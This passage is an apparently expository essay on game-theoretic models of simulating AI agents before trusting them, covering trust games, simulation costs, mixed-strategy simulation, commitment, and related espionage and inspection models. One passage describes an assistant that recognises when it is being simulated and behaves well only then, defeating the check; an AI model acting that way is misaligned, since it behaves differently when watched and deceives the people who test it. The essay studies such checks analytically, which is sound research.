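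Bob earns 25 in the simulation equilibrium at any cost between 0 and 20, so if he is confident that Alice will simulate, he has no reason to make simulation cheaper within that range. He does have a reason to lower the cost if it is above 20, or if he fears that she will walk out. Suppose simulation costs 7 and he pays her 7.1 each time she simulates. She then always simulates, he always cooperates, and he gets 17.9 for certain, instead of 25 in one equilibrium and nothing in the other. In their later work on randomisation, Kovařík and colleagues mention that Bob might subsidise simulation or make his robot easier to understand, though they assume in their analysis that neither player controls the cost.

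At the other extreme, if *c* exceeds the difference between the simulator's highest possible payoff and the payoff she can guarantee herself, nobody simulates and the players are back in the base game. In the trust game this difference is 25 − 0 = 25, slightly above the actual limit of 20. In other games, the equilibria of the base game can return one by one as *c* rises, because each is an equilibrium of the simulation game exactly when *c* is at least the value of information in that equilibrium. If the simulated player's action is certain, that value is zero, as it was for Bagwell's follower, so every pure-strategy equilibrium of the base game remains an equilibrium even when simulation is free.

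### Where simulation helps both players

The trust game belongs to a larger class that Kovařík and colleagues call generalised trust games, in which both players would do strictly better than in any equilibrium of the base game if the simulated player could commit to a pure strategy. They prove that when the cost of simulation is low enough, such a game has a simulation equilibrium that is a strict Pareto improvement over every equilibrium of the base game. The theorem's one technical condition is that if the simulator has two equally good responses to an action, the other player must be indifferent between them.

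The proof follows the same steps as the solution of the trust game. It starts with the action Bob would most like to commit to and Alice's best response to it. Both players prefer this pair to every equilibrium of the base game, so it can't be one itself. Alice is already playing a best response, so Bob must be able to gain by switching to another action. In the simplest case, he mostly plays the action he would have committed to and occasionally switches, while Alice mixes between her best response and simulating him. The probability that he switches is proportional to the simulation cost *c*, so as *c* falls, both payoffs approach what they would be under commitment.

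How low the cost of simulation must be depends on the game, and in the trust game it must be below 20. The theorem guarantees only that a better equilibrium exists. A worse one can exist alongside it, as the walk-out equilibrium shows, and the theorem doesn't explain how Alice and Bob could move from the worse one to the better one.

A low simulation cost also makes many games easier to solve. If the payoffs contain no ties or other coincidences and *c* is below the first positive breakpoint, each player uses at most two actions in any equilibrium. A computer can then find every equilibrium in time proportional to the size of the payoff table. With specially chosen payoffs, however, a simulation game can be as hard to solve as any other game of similar size. Kovařík and colleagues also show that it is co-NP-hard to decide whether simulation creates an equilibrium at least as good for both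 players as every equilibrium of the base game, so no known method solves this problem quickly for all large games.

### Where cheap simulation does harm

Bob welcomes simulation in the trust game because Alice can't otherwise see when he is honest. In other games, a player needs to keep his action hidden. This is clearest in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. Suppose that Alice and Bob each pick a number from 1 to 10. Bob pays Alice 1 if the numbers match, and otherwise she pays him 1. Without simulation, both pick at random, and Bob wins 0.8 per round on average. If Alice can learn his number for a fee of 1, she does so every time. She then breaks even, which is 0.8 per round better than before, while Bob loses 1 per round, which is 1.8 worse. The difference of 1 goes on the fee.

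Kovařík and colleagues prove that in every zero-sum game, at any cost of simulation, the simulator does at least as well as in the base game, because she can always choose not to simulate, and the simulated player does no better.

Simulation can also hurt the player who has it, which is more surprising because she doesn't have to use it. An example is the commitment game, which is the same as Conitzer's small leader-follower game except that the follower gets 2 instead of 1 when she plays Left and the leader plays Up. Here Bob is the player who would like to lead, and Alice's payoffs are listed first.

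| | Bob plays Up | Bob plays Down |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice plays Left** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Alice plays Right** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |

As in Conitzer's game, Bob gets 1 by playing Up but would get 2 if he could commit to Down. Without simulation, he plays Up and Alice gets 2. If she can simulate him, there is a new equilibrium in which she simulates half the time and plays Right otherwise, while he plays Up with probability *c*/2 and Down the rest of the time. He earns 2 and she earns 1 − *c*/2. At a simulation cost of *c* = 0.2, she earns 0.9, less than half of the 2 she gets without simulation.

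The original equilibrium remains when simulation costs zero or more, so Alice may avoid the harm. But if somebody pays her a small amount to simulate, simulating becomes better for her whatever Bob has chosen, and she can't credibly promise not to do it. Bob then always plays Down. Alice gets 1 plus the payment, so she does better than in the original equilibrium only if the payment exceeds 1.

The same thing happens in the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. If Alice is sure to see what Bob will do, he drives straight and she swerves. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together or settle for a hare each. Here a subsidy for simulation helps both players, because Bob can safely go for the stag, knowing that Alice will see this and join him.

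The ability to simulate can leave both players worse off, as in an example about a password. Alice proposes a joint business to Bob that would earn each of them 100. If he accepts, he puts the profits into an account protected by a four-letter password, which Alice can try to guess. If she guesses correctly, she ends up with 200 and he with −10. If she guesses wrongly, she goes to prison, which gives her −999. There are 456,976 possible passwords, so she doesn't try, and the business goes ahead. But if she can simulate Bob for less than 100, she can learn the password and gain 100 by stealing his share. Bob foresees this and turns the business down, so each of them gets nothing instead of the 100 they would earn if simulation were too expensive for Alice to use.

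Simulation does damage in the password game because it reveals everything Bob does, including his password. Alice already trusted him to be honest, so she had nothing useful to learn about his honesty. A narrower test that showed whether he would cooperate without revealing his password would do no damage, but the model doesn't include one.

Finally, Kovařík and colleagues give an example in which the best cost of simulation is neither very low nor very high. Bob can offer Alice one of two deals, and either player can refuse and get 0. One deal is the joint business with the password. In the other, Alice wins 150 from Bob if she guesses a number and loses 150 to him if she doesn't, but the range is so wide that she almost always fails. If simulation is too expensive to use, Bob would choose the guessing deal, so Alice refuses. If it is free, Alice would beat him in the guessing deal and rob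 him in the business, so Bob refuses.

Now suppose a simulation costs 101. Simulating gains Alice 100 if Bob has chosen the business and 300 if he has chosen the guessing deal, so she is indifferent to simulating when the chance of the guessing deal is 1 in 200. Bob is indifferent between the two choices when she simulates about 26% of the time. In this equilibrium Alice earns 98.75 and Bob about 71. (Kovařík and colleagues print 1 in 400, which doesn't fit their payoffs. They also give 25% and 75 for Bob's side, which would be right if Bob got 0 instead of −10 when robbed.) If losing the guessing deal cost Bob 300 instead of 150, he would earn more, about 84, because Alice would have to simulate only about 15% of the time to deter him.

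### What the model assumes

These results assume that simulation is perfectly accurate, covers everything the other player does, and reveals the outcome of any randomising. In the trust game, for example, Bob must not be able to toss a coin after Alice has simulated him.

Bob's assistant must also be unable to recognise a simulation and react to it. Suppose a dishonest assistant recognises the simulation with probability *t* and behaves well whenever it does. Even if Alice simulates every time, Bob earns 150*t* by defecting, which is more than 25 when *t* exceeds one sixth. He then always defects, and Alice walks out. So if simulation misses more than one dishonest assistant in six, it can't support any trust in this game, even if it is free. Kovařík and colleagues expect this assumption to become harder to satisfy as AI agents become more capable.

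The model assumes that only Alice can simulate. If Bob could simulate her too, he might find out whether she was going to check, and he could then defect only when she wasn't. The model also assumes that Alice always plays a best response to what she learns, so she can't use the simulation to back up a threat. For example, she might want to demand 40 of the 50 in profit and threaten to walk out if Bob's program offers less. But once she sees that he is offering an honest deal on the usual terms, walking out would cost her 25, and Bob knows she won't do it.

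Philosophers have long discussed similar puzzles, including Newcomb's problem and Parfit's hitchhiker. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver will rescue a stranded traveller only if he predicts that the traveller will pay him afterwards. Kovařík and colleagues describe this as a variant of the trust game with simulation in which the predictor's behaviour is usually fixed in advance. If Alice had to simulate every time, Bob would always cooperate. He defects 7% of the time only because she can choose whether to simulate and would rather not pay for it.

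The model also covers only a single deal. When people meet repeatedly, players who use secret knowledge too often may reveal that they have it. Wang (2024), in *Strategically Acting on Information*, models an informed player who can correctly guess the other player's move in every round and earns 1 each time he chooses to do so. The other player estimates from his record how well he can guess, and leaves for good once her estimate passes a limit. If he is impatient, he guesses correctly every round until she leaves, but if he is patient, he deliberately guesses wrong often enough to keep her playing forever. This applies to games like the password game, in which being simulated harms Bob, whereas an honest Bob in the trust game loses nothing when Alice simulates him.

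### Spies with unreliable information

Economists had modelled something similar to simulation before AI agents became a reason to study it. In *Games with espionage*, Solan and Yariv (2004) let one player buy noisy information about the other's decisions before play begins. According to Wang, the more the spy pays, the more precise the information is. Alice's programmer instead charges a fixed price for information that is always correct.

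In games with two actions for each player, leaving aside special cases, Solan and Yariv find that the cost of information determines whether the spy buys it but not how much he buys. This resembles the constant simulation rate. They also find that the spy treats his information as if it were certain, even though he knows it can be wrong.

The trust game shows how this can happen. Suppose Alice can buy a signal that is correct with probability *a*, whichever action Bob chooses, and she trusts him only when it indicates that he will cooperate. Bob earns 25*a* on average by cooperating and 150(1 − *a*) by defecting, so he is indifferent when *a* = 6/7. Suppose also that a signal with accuracy *a* costs 56(*a* − ½)², so each improvement costs more than the last. In equilibrium, Alice buys an accuracy of 6/7 for about 7.1 and always follows the signal, even though she knows it is wrong one time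 in seven. Bob defects 20% of the time, and she earns about 7.1 after paying for the signal. If the price of every signal falls by an eighth, she still buys an accuracy of 6/7, but Bob defects only 13% of the time and her payoff rises to about 10.4.

Noise also lowers Bob's earnings, from 25 when simulation is exact to about 21.4, because Alice turns him away one time in seven when he is honest. An honest Bob therefore has a reason to want a better test too, whereas with exact simulation only Alice bears the loss.

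Solan and Yariv (1998) apply the idea to the chain-store model in *Games with Espionage*, an earlier version of the same work. In this model, a firm is deciding whether to enter a market, and the established firm can either start a price war or accommodate the newcomer. A price war would hurt the established firm too, so it prefers to accommodate once the newcomer has entered. It would like to commit to fighting to keep the newcomer out, but the threat isn't credible. Solan and Yariv find that when the newcomer can spy cheaply, some established firms plan to fight and others plan to accommodate. In the 2004 article, they add that spying occurs in chain-store models if and only if the established firm's ability to lead would change the payoffs.

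Wang attributes their results to two opposing effects. The spy gains from knowing more, but the other player knows she is being watched, which gives her something like the advantage of moving first. The second effect harms Alice in the commitment game. Wang also reports a 2014 study by Barrachina, Tauman and Urbano in which the established firm benefits from being spied on when both firms know how accurate the spying is, and benefits more as the spying becomes more accurate. When only the newcomer knows the accuracy, more accurate spying helps the newcomer instead.

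*Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information* (Young and Belmonte, 2020) replaces the noisy signal with an "oracle" that gives either the correct answer or no answer. The buyer pays for a higher chance of an answer. In the trust game, if each percentage point of that chance costs 0.07, Alice can pay 5.83 for a five-in-six chance and trust Bob when she gets no answer, while Bob defects 7% of the time. This matches the simulation equilibrium, except that the oracle randomises instead of Alice.

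The result changes if each extra percentage point in the chance of an answer costs more than the last. Young and Belmonte give an example in which the buyer wins 1 from the other player by matching one of his actions and 2 by matching the other. As information gets cheaper, she at first buys a higher chance of an answer, and he doesn't change his behaviour. She keeps him indifferent by changing what she does when the oracle gives no answer. Once the chance reaches one half, she stops buying more, and he begins to avoid the action that could lose him 2. A fall in the price of information can therefore lead to more checking in one range of prices and safer behaviour by the other player in the next.

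## Theory: simulating a player who can randomise

In pure-strategy simulation, Alice can predict the result of any coin toss in Bob's program. Bob can prevent this by having the program take its random numbers from a physical source that nobody else can reproduce. Alice can then learn from the code how likely each action is, but not which one the program will take. In their paper on unpredictable randomisation, Kovařík and colleagues call this mixed-strategy simulation. In the basic trust game, it gives Alice no reason to simulate, however little simulation costs.

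### Seeing the odds but not the draw

Suppose Bob sends a robot to play rock-paper-scissors against Alice. The robot could pick each action with probability one third, using its own random numbers. With mixed-strategy simulation, Alice learns only that the three actions are equally likely, which doesn't help her. With pure-strategy simulation, she would learn the action itself and win every round. Bob could instead choose an action at random himself and send a robot that can play only that action. Both kinds of simulation would then reveal the action, because Bob made the random choice before Alice simulated the robot.

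Suppose Bob sends the random robot 30% of the time and the rock robot 70% of the time, and a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. He then plays rock 80% of the time, so if Alice doesn't simulate him, she plays paper and earns 0.7 on average. Pure-strategy simulation would raise this to 1 before the fee. With mixed-strategy simulation she learns which robot she faces, but this doesn't help her, because paper beats the rock robot and does as well as any other move against the random one. Learning the probabilities is worth the fee only if Bob might be using robots with different best replies.

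Every equilibrium of the base game therefore survives at any positive simulation cost. Bob can put all his randomising inside one robot. In equilibrium Alice already knows the robot's probabilities, so she has no reason to pay to simulate it. In the number-guessing game, for example, Bob can use a robot that draws its own number and still win 0.8 on average. With pure-strategy simulation, that equilibrium did not survive when the simulation cost was low.

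### How trust collapses

Kovařík and colleagues use a trust game with slightly different payoffs from the savings story. Alice can lend Bob $100,000, which earns a profit of $40,000 for them to share, or which his robot can steal. In thousands of dollars, the payoffs are:

| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts** | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

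A simulation costs Alice 2. If it revealed Bob's exact action, this game would work like the earlier one. Bob would defect 2% of the time, and Alice would simulate 80% of the time and otherwise trust him blindly. On average, Alice would earn 17.6 and Bob would earn 20.

With mixed-strategy simulation, suppose that Bob is about to send a robot that always cooperates. He could send one that cooperates 99% of the time instead. If Alice simulates it, she won't walk out over a 1% risk, and Bob earns slightly more. The same reasoning lets him go further. If the robot cooperates with probability *p*, Alice's expected payoff from trusting it is

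20*p* − 100(1 − *p*) = 120*p* − 100.

At *p* = 85% this is 2, which just covers her fee. But Bob can lower the rate further, because by the time Alice decides whether to trust the robot, she has already paid the 2 and can't get it back. If the robot cooperates 84% of the time, trusting it gives her 0.8, which is better than walking out with nothing, so she trusts it and loses 1.2 overall. Bob can therefore go as low as 5/6, where trusting is only just worthwhile. (Kovařík and colleagues print this rate as 83.5%, but 100/120 is 83.3%.) He would then earn 33.3 from each deal instead of 20.

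Alice can foresee this. If there is any chance that she will simulate, Bob does better with a robot that cooperates exactly five times in six than with one that cooperates more often. She will therefore only ever find robots that are worth nothing to her, and simulating lowers her payoff by 2. So she never simulates, Bob's robot always defects, and she walks out.

This result arises because Alice can't hold out for a more cooperative robot after paying the fee. Nothing in the model lets her commit to refusing one that cooperates less than, say, 90% of the time. The result doesn't depend on the model's assumption that she trusts the robot when she is indifferent. If she walked away instead, Bob would raise the cooperation rate slightly, and her gain would still be far too small to cover the fee. A lower fee doesn't help either, because Bob leaves her no gain to cover even a small one.

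The savings game breaks down in the same way. The critical rate is 80%, and Bob would earn 50 if Alice trusted a robot set to it. He did well from this same mixed promise when he could make it and Alice could see it for free. Once she has to pay to see it, she won't look, and he gets nothing. Being able to randomise leaves Bob worse off. If he could prove that his robot had no source of random numbers, the two kinds of simulation would be the same, and he could earn 25 again.

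Bob might also pay Alice to simulate. If he gives her 2.1 for each simulation in the game above, she always simulates, his robot cooperates five times in six, and he keeps about 31.2 while she earns 0.1. Kovařík and colleagues doubt that this would work in practice, because Alice would be tempted to do a careless analysis and keep part of the money.

The collapse extends to any game in which the robot sees Alice's action before choosing its own. The trust game is one such game, since the robot's choice matters only after Alice has handed over the money. Kovařík and colleagues prove that in these games, mixed-strategy simulation never adds an equilibrium that is better for both players than all the existing ones. They assume only that the robot never picks a response when another would be better for both. The proof generalises Bob's trick. Bob picks the action he wants from Alice and programs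 the robot to respond as harshly as possible to every other action. He can then make the robot less and less generous towards the action he wants, until Alice gets no more than she could guarantee herself anyway and so has no reason to pay for a simulation.

### Partial trust

Alice does better if she has a good alternative to full trust. Kovařík and colleagues add a third option, in which she secretly registers her business somewhere with higher taxes but safer banks, which lowers the profit but limits what the robot can steal.

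| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Alice trusts partially** | 10, 10 | −25, 25 |
| **Alice trusts fully** | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |

Without simulation nothing changes, because Bob still gains by defecting against either kind of trust. But if Alice simulates, Bob can no longer lower the robot's cooperation rate, *p*, to 5/6. Partial trust is worth 35*p* − 25 to her and full trust is worth 120*p* − 100, so she switches to partial trust if *p* falls below 75/85, or 88.2%. (Kovařík and colleagues print 88.3%.) Bob earns 29.4 from full trust at that rate and at most 14.3 from a robot that Alice trusts only partially, so he stops at 88.2%. Each deal with such a robot is worth 5.9 to Alice, which she can put towards the fee.

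Alice still can't simulate every time, since she could save the fee by trusting partially without simulating. In equilibrium, Bob usually sends the 88.2% robot but sometimes sends one that always defects, while Alice sometimes simulates and otherwise trusts partially. When she simulates, she fully trusts the first robot and walks out on the second. Simulating saves her 25 whenever Bob has sent the second robot, so she is indifferent between simulating and trusting partially when he sends it with probability *c*/25, where *c* is the fee. With a fee of 2, this probability is 8%. Alice then simulates 31% of the time and earns about 3.4, while Bob earns about 17.2.

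| At a simulation cost of 2, in the best equilibrium | Basic trust game | With partial trust |
|---|---|---|
| **No simulation** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Simulation reveals the action** | 17.6, 20 | 17.6, 20 |
| **Simulation reveals only the probabilities** | 0, 0 | 3.4, 17.2 |

Both players gain from mixed-strategy simulation here, but Alice earns only about a fifth of what she would if she could see the action itself. Her payoff is 5.88 − 1.24*c*, so the equilibrium disappears once a simulation costs more than about 4.8.

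Kovařík and colleagues show that a partial option works only if it offers a better ratio of gain to risk than full trust does. In their game the ratio is 10 to 25 for partial trust and 20 to 100 for full trust. Suppose instead that Alice could lend half the money, for payoffs of 10 each if the robot cooperates, and −50 for her and 50 for Bob if it defects. She would break even at a cooperation rate of 5/6, as with the full loan, so Bob could still push her down to zero. She could get the same result by tossing a coin between full trust and walking out.

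Bob must also value full trust enough more than partial trust. Otherwise he could lower the cooperation rate to 71.4%, where partial trust only breaks even, leaving Alice no profit to pay the fee. Finally, the robot must not be able to tell the two kinds of trust apart, so Alice registers the business secretly. If it could, Bob could have it always defect against partial trust and cooperate five times in six against full trust, and she would again get nothing.

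### Finding the right place, and keeping a password

Simulation can also be worthwhile because Alice learns something other than whether Bob is honest. In another of the games, she and Bob each start by choosing one of two projects or staying out for a sure payoff of 1. If they choose different projects, each gets 0. If they choose the same project, they play a trust game. If Bob is honest, each gets 20, and if he steals, Alice gets −99 and he gets 40. If Alice walks out at that stage, she gets 9 on the first project or 10 on the second, and Bob gets −99.

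Without simulation, Bob's robot would steal on either project, so Alice would walk out. Bob therefore stays out, and so does she. With mixed-strategy simulation, Bob still sets the robot's cooperation rate so that trusting it is no better for Alice than walking out, but walking out now gives her a payoff of 9 or 10, depending on the project. Bob slightly prefers the first project because the robot can cooperate less often there, about 90.8% of the time instead of 91.6%, while Alice prefers the second.

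At a simulation cost of 2, there is an equilibrium in which Bob's robot goes to the second project 78% of the time and to the first 22% of the time. Alice almost always simulates to find out which, and otherwise goes straight to the second. They earn about 7.8 and 21.7, far more than the 1 each gets by staying out. This result holds only if they disagree about which project is best and Bob loses enough when Alice walks out.

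Simulation helps less when players need to coordinate but have no trust problem. If Alice and Bob only have to choose the same café, mixed-strategy simulation adds equilibria that are better than the one in which they each choose among all the cafés at random. But none of these new equilibria gives both players more than they could get by agreeing on a café in advance.

Neither kind of simulation is always better, but mixed-strategy simulation is better for protecting secrets. In the password game, pure-strategy simulation ruined an otherwise good deal by revealing Bob's password. Mixed-strategy simulation reveals only probabilities, so it can't reveal a password that Bob's robot generates at random, and the deal still goes ahead. Kovařík and colleagues add a password to the partial-trust game and let Bob opt out. In that game, mixed-strategy simulation makes both players better off, whereas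 pure-strategy simulation makes Bob opt out, which leaves both worse off than if Alice had walked out.

Kovařík and colleagues also show that no simple rule is likely to cover all games. As with pure-strategy simulation, it is computationally hard to tell whether mixed-strategy simulation adds an equilibrium better than all the existing ones. The problem is NP-hard whether "better" means a higher payoff for both players, for one of them, in total or for whoever gets less. The proof uses a game with two parts. One part is a choice between two identical trust games, where simulation always makes a good outcome possible. The other part has an equally good equilibrium without simulation only if a given network contains a pattern that is hard to find. Telling whether simulation improves on what was already possible therefore requires telling whether the network contains that pattern.

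### Learning probabilities from samples

So far, Alice has paid a single fee to learn the robot's exact probabilities. This is reasonable if the robot's code contains a line that sets its cooperation rate to 88.2%. But if she can only run the program, each run shows her one action, so she has to estimate the rate from many runs.

Suppose she wants to tell a robot that cooperates 88.2% of the time from one that cooperates 83.3% of the time. She accepts a 5% chance of passing the worse robot and wants a 90% chance of passing the better one. By the usual normal approximation, she needs about 440 runs and should pass a robot that cooperates in at least 380 of them. The number of runs grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap, so she would need about 4,100 to tell 83.3% from 85%, the rate at which she would recover a fee of 2 in the basic trust game. The partial-trust equilibrium requires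 a simulation to cost less than about $4,800, so even if 440 runs were enough to reveal the exact rate, each could cost at most about $11.

Alice needs far fewer runs to catch a robot that always defects. A robot that cooperates 88.2% of the time defects twice in a row less than 2% of the time, so two runs are nearly enough to tell the two apart. She needs the other 438 to stop Bob from lowering his mostly cooperative robot's cooperation rate by a few points.

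A stricter test needs fewer runs. In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026), a simulator tests an agent several times in a row and deploys it only if it behaves as intended every time. The agent can't distinguish the tests from reality. If it misbehaves with some fixed probability, its chance of passing shrinks exponentially with the number of tests. A robot that cooperates five times in six would pass 17 such tests less than 5% of the time. But the 88.2% robot would pass only 12% of the time, so the test would also reject most of the robots Alice wants. Alice would also find the rule hard to follow, because after seeing one defection in 17 runs, her best estimate of the cooperation rate would be 94%, and she would rather trust the robot than walk out. This second problem doesn't arise in the paper's model, which fixes the simulator's rule in advance.

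Sampling also changes what Bob should promise. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (Muthukumar and Sahai, 2019) studies a leader who commits to a mixed strategy and a follower who sees only a finite number of plays from it. She treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities and best responds to them. In one example, the leader takes an action with probability *p*. He earns *p* if the follower believes that this probability is at most one half, and loses *p* if she believes it is higher. If she knows *p*, his best commitment is exactly one half, which earns him 0.5. But if she estimates it from an odd number of observations, however large, her estimate is too high half the time, and the same commitment earns him zero on average.

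The best mixed commitment is usually at the edge of the range in which the follower responds as the leader wants, so even a tiny error can change her response. Muthukumar and Sahai prove, for games in which the leader has two actions, that if the best commitment is mixed and his payoff drops suddenly at the edge, his loss doesn't vanish as the follower observes more plays. Zero-sum games have no such drop, and a follower who misjudges the leader in them only hurts herself and helps him. In one zero-sum example, the leader's average payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.75 when the follower sees a single play.

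The leader can fix this by moving his commitment slightly inside the edge, and further inside when the follower has made fewer observations. His payoff then approaches what he would earn if she knew his strategy exactly. Muthukumar and Sahai tested this on randomly generated security games, in which a defender protects one of five targets and an attacker chooses one to attack. On average, the adjusted commitments did much better than the unadjusted ones, even with many observations. Muthukumar and Sahai also show that a leader can gain little by exploiting the follower's errors, because any gain over the full-information payoff shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of observations.

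Bob's robot in the basic trust game is a commitment of this fragile kind. Suppose Alice runs it 440 times and trusts it if it cooperates in at least five runs out of six. A robot set to cooperate at a rate of exactly 5/6 passes only about half the time. Bob does better with a rate of about 87%, which passes 98% of the time and earns him about 30 on average. Alice then gains about 4 before the cost of the test, whereas she gained nothing with an exact test. If the 440 runs cost her 2 in total, the noise makes simulation worthwhile.

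But this works only if Alice judges the robot by the test results alone. Muthukumar and Sahai's follower does so because she doesn't know the leader's payoffs, but Alice knows Bob's. If she can work out that he will choose 87%, she will attribute poor results to bad luck and trust the robot anyway. Bob can then lower the rate again, and she has no reason to run the test. Kovařík and colleagues leave simulation by repeated sampling to future work, so it remains open whether two players who know each other's payoffs could sustain any trust this way.

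## Theory: when simulation replaces commitment and when it depends on it

Whether simulation and commitment are substitutes depends mostly on who makes the commitment. If Bob commits to cooperating, Alice has no reason to simulate him. If Alice commits to simulating Bob, simulation becomes more valuable to her, because he can't hope that she will skip it to save the fee and trust him anyway. The two commitments also differ greatly in how strong they must be.

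### Four ways to make the same deal

In the savings game, Kovařík and colleagues found an equilibrium in which Alice simulates Bob with probability 5/6 and Bob defects with probability *c*/100. Neither of their papers on simulation also lets the players make commitments, so the other three rows of the table below are not published results. They come from applying the same arithmetic to the same payoffs, in thousands of dollars, and leave out anything Alice pays to make her own promise binding.

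| Arrangement | Payoffs (Alice, Bob) | Payoffs when *c* = 7 | Works when | Commitment power needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice simulates, nobody makes a commitment | 25 − 1.25*c*, 25 | 16.25, 25 | *c* is below 20 | none |
| Bob binds himself to cooperate | 25, 25 − *k* | 25, 25 − *k* | *k* is below 25 | 125 (Bob) |
| Alice binds herself to simulate every time | 25 − *c*, 25 | 18, 25 | *c* is below 25 | *c* (Alice) |
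| Alice binds herself to simulate just over 5/6 of the time | about 25 − 5*c*/6, 25 | 19.17, 25 | *c* is below 30 | *c* (Alice) |

If Alice simulates every time, Bob gets 25 by cooperating and nothing by defecting, so he cooperates and she earns 25 − *c*. She can do slightly better by promising to simulate just over 5/6 of the time, which is still enough to make him cooperate and saves her the fee *c* in the other deals.

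When Alice commits to simulating, she simulates at almost the same rate as she does without a commitment, but her payoff rises because Bob stops defecting. He can be honest every time because her commitment keeps her simulating.

Alice's promise can also be much weaker than Bob's, because when she knows that Bob will cooperate, she would gain only the fee by breaking hers. If the fee is 7, she has to resist a gain of 7, while Bob has to resist a gain of 125.

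Her promise also removes the equilibrium in which she always walks out. If nobody makes a commitment, that equilibrium exists at any positive fee. Even if Bob fears that Alice will walk out whenever she doesn't simulate, he still earns 25 each time she simulates an honest assistant and nothing when she simulates a dishonest one. Cooperating is therefore his best choice whatever she does in the remaining deals.

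### Bob's commitment is a substitute for simulation

The four-way comparison of Milgrom and Roberts makes this precise. The next table gives the payoffs at a fee of 7, assuming that Alice and Bob reach the better equilibrium when she can simulate him and nobody commits.

| | Neither tool | Simulation only | Commitment only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bob can commit: Alice's payoff** | 0 | 16.25 | 25 | 25 |
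| **Bob can commit: Bob's payoff** | 0 | 25 | 25 − *k* | 25 − *k* |
| **Alice can commit: Alice's payoff** | 0 | 16.25 | 0 | 19.17 |
| **Alice can commit: Bob's payoff** | 0 | 25 | 0 | 25 |

Simulation adds 16.25 to Alice's payoff and 25 to Bob's if Bob has made no commitment, and adds nothing to either if he has. For both players, Bob's commitment and Alice's simulation are therefore substitutes. This doesn't depend on *k*, which is subtracted from Bob's payoff when he commits, whether or not Alice can simulate him.

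Since one tool can replace the other, Alice and Bob should use the cheaper one. Together they earn 50 − *k* if Bob binds himself and 50 − 1.25*c* if Alice simulates without a commitment. Bob's commitment is therefore better for the pair when *k* is below 1.25*c*, or 8.75 when the fee *c* is 7. If Alice can commit to simulating at the 5/6 rate at no cost, the limit falls to 5*c*/6, or 5.83. If she has to pay to confirm that Bob's commitment is real, that cost is added to *k* in the comparison.

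Bob may still decline to pay for the commitment. He earns 25 in all three arrangements with simulation, so if he expects Alice to simulate him, a commitment that costs 5 lowers his payoff to 20. Alice gets the whole benefit, as her payoff rises from 16.25 to 25. She could offer to pay his lawyer, and would gain at any price up to 8.75. Bob has a reason to pay for the commitment himself only if he fears that Alice will walk out. If he puts the probability of this at *r*, he would pay up to 25*r*, or 5 if the chance is one in five. When simulation costs more than 20, Alice won't use it without a commitment, and Bob would pay up to 25.

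Bob has more to gain from a mixed commitment. Without simulation, he could bind himself to defect just under 20% of the time and keep almost the whole 50. This no longer works if Alice can learn his exact action for 7, because a 20% risk of defection makes simulation worth 20 to her. She would simulate him every time and turn him away whenever he was going to defect, leaving him with only 20. His best commitment is to defect just under 7% of the time, so that simulating him isn't quite worth the fee. Alice then trusts him without simulating and earns 16.25, while Bob earns 33.75. Alice never pays for a simulation, but her option to buy one limits how much Bob can take.

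### Alice's commitment complements her simulation

The last two rows of the table show a different pattern. Alice gains nothing by committing herself if she can't simulate. If she committed to trusting Bob, he would rob her, and she already walks out without committing to it. Simulation adds 16.25 to her payoff if she can't commit and 19.17 if she can, so the two tools are complements for her. For Bob, simulation adds 25 either way, which is the borderline between complements and substitutes.

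The extra benefit to Alice, and so the most she would pay to make her promise binding, is 5*c*/12. This is about 2.9 at a fee of 7 and grows with the fee until *c* reaches 20, where it is 8.3. Above 20, simulation without a commitment no longer supports any trust, so neither tool is worth anything without the other, which makes them complements for both players. At a fee of 24, for example, Alice earns 5 and Bob earns 25 if she binds herself to the 5/6 rate, and both get nothing if she doesn't. The tools are also complements for both players at lower fees if Alice and Bob would otherwise be in the equilibrium where she walks out.

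Alice could commit to simulating by paying the programmer in advance and showing Bob the receipt. She would then save nothing by skipping the simulation, unless the programmer secretly refunded her. A promise to simulate at a rate of 5/6 is harder to arrange. She could roll a die in front of Bob and simulate his assistant unless it shows a six, but she must roll it after he has given the assistant its final instructions, because if he saw a six first, he would tell the assistant to steal. He also can't tell from a single deal whether she is keeping to the promised rate. Promising to simulate every time costs her an extra *c*/6, or about 1.2, but may be worth it because Bob can notice at once if she breaks that promise.

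Alice could also put somebody else in charge. Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, studies a government that wants to commit to an income tax audit policy. The government can do as well as it would with full commitment by giving a manager authority over the audits and paying him through a simple incentive scheme based only on publicly observable totals. It does worse if it keeps the authority and commits directly to the same totals. Alice's equivalent would be an inspector whose pay makes him want to inspect even when she would rather save the money.

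The classification is less clear-cut if Bob can make only a partial commitment. Suppose he can sign a contract that makes him pay a court 100 if he actually robs Alice. Robbing her would still net him 50, so the contract can't support trust on its own. If Alice simulates him but hasn't bound herself, the contract changes only how often she simulates. She now needs to simulate only half the time to keep him indifferent, but he still defects 7% of the time, the rate that keeps her indifferent. She earns 16.25 and he earns 25, just as they would without the contract.

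If Alice has bound herself to simulate, however, Bob's contract lets her lower her promised rate from 5/6 to just over 1/2, and her payoff rises from 19.17 to 21.5. A commitment from Bob that is strong enough to work alone replaces simulation, but a weaker one can let Alice promise to simulate less often.

### Inspectors and auditors who announce their plans

Arms-control researchers reached a similar conclusion decades earlier. An inspection game models an inspector with limited resources who checks whether another party, the inspectee, is obeying rules it would like to break. The inspectee might be a country that has promised not to divert nuclear material, or a passenger who might not have bought a ticket. In 1966 Michael Maschler introduced inspector leadership, in which the inspector announces and commits to a randomised inspection plan. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and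 Zamir, 1995) surveys the field and concludes that leadership applies naturally to these games.

*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel 2014) analyses a sequential version. The inspector has a fixed number of inspections to spread over a larger number of periods, and he catches a violation only if he inspects in the same period. The inspectee sees each inspection and can count how many are left. Without commitment, both sides randomise in each period until the inspections run out. If the inspector can commit, he inspects with the same probabilities, but the inspectee obeys the rules until the inspections run out, and the inspector is better off.

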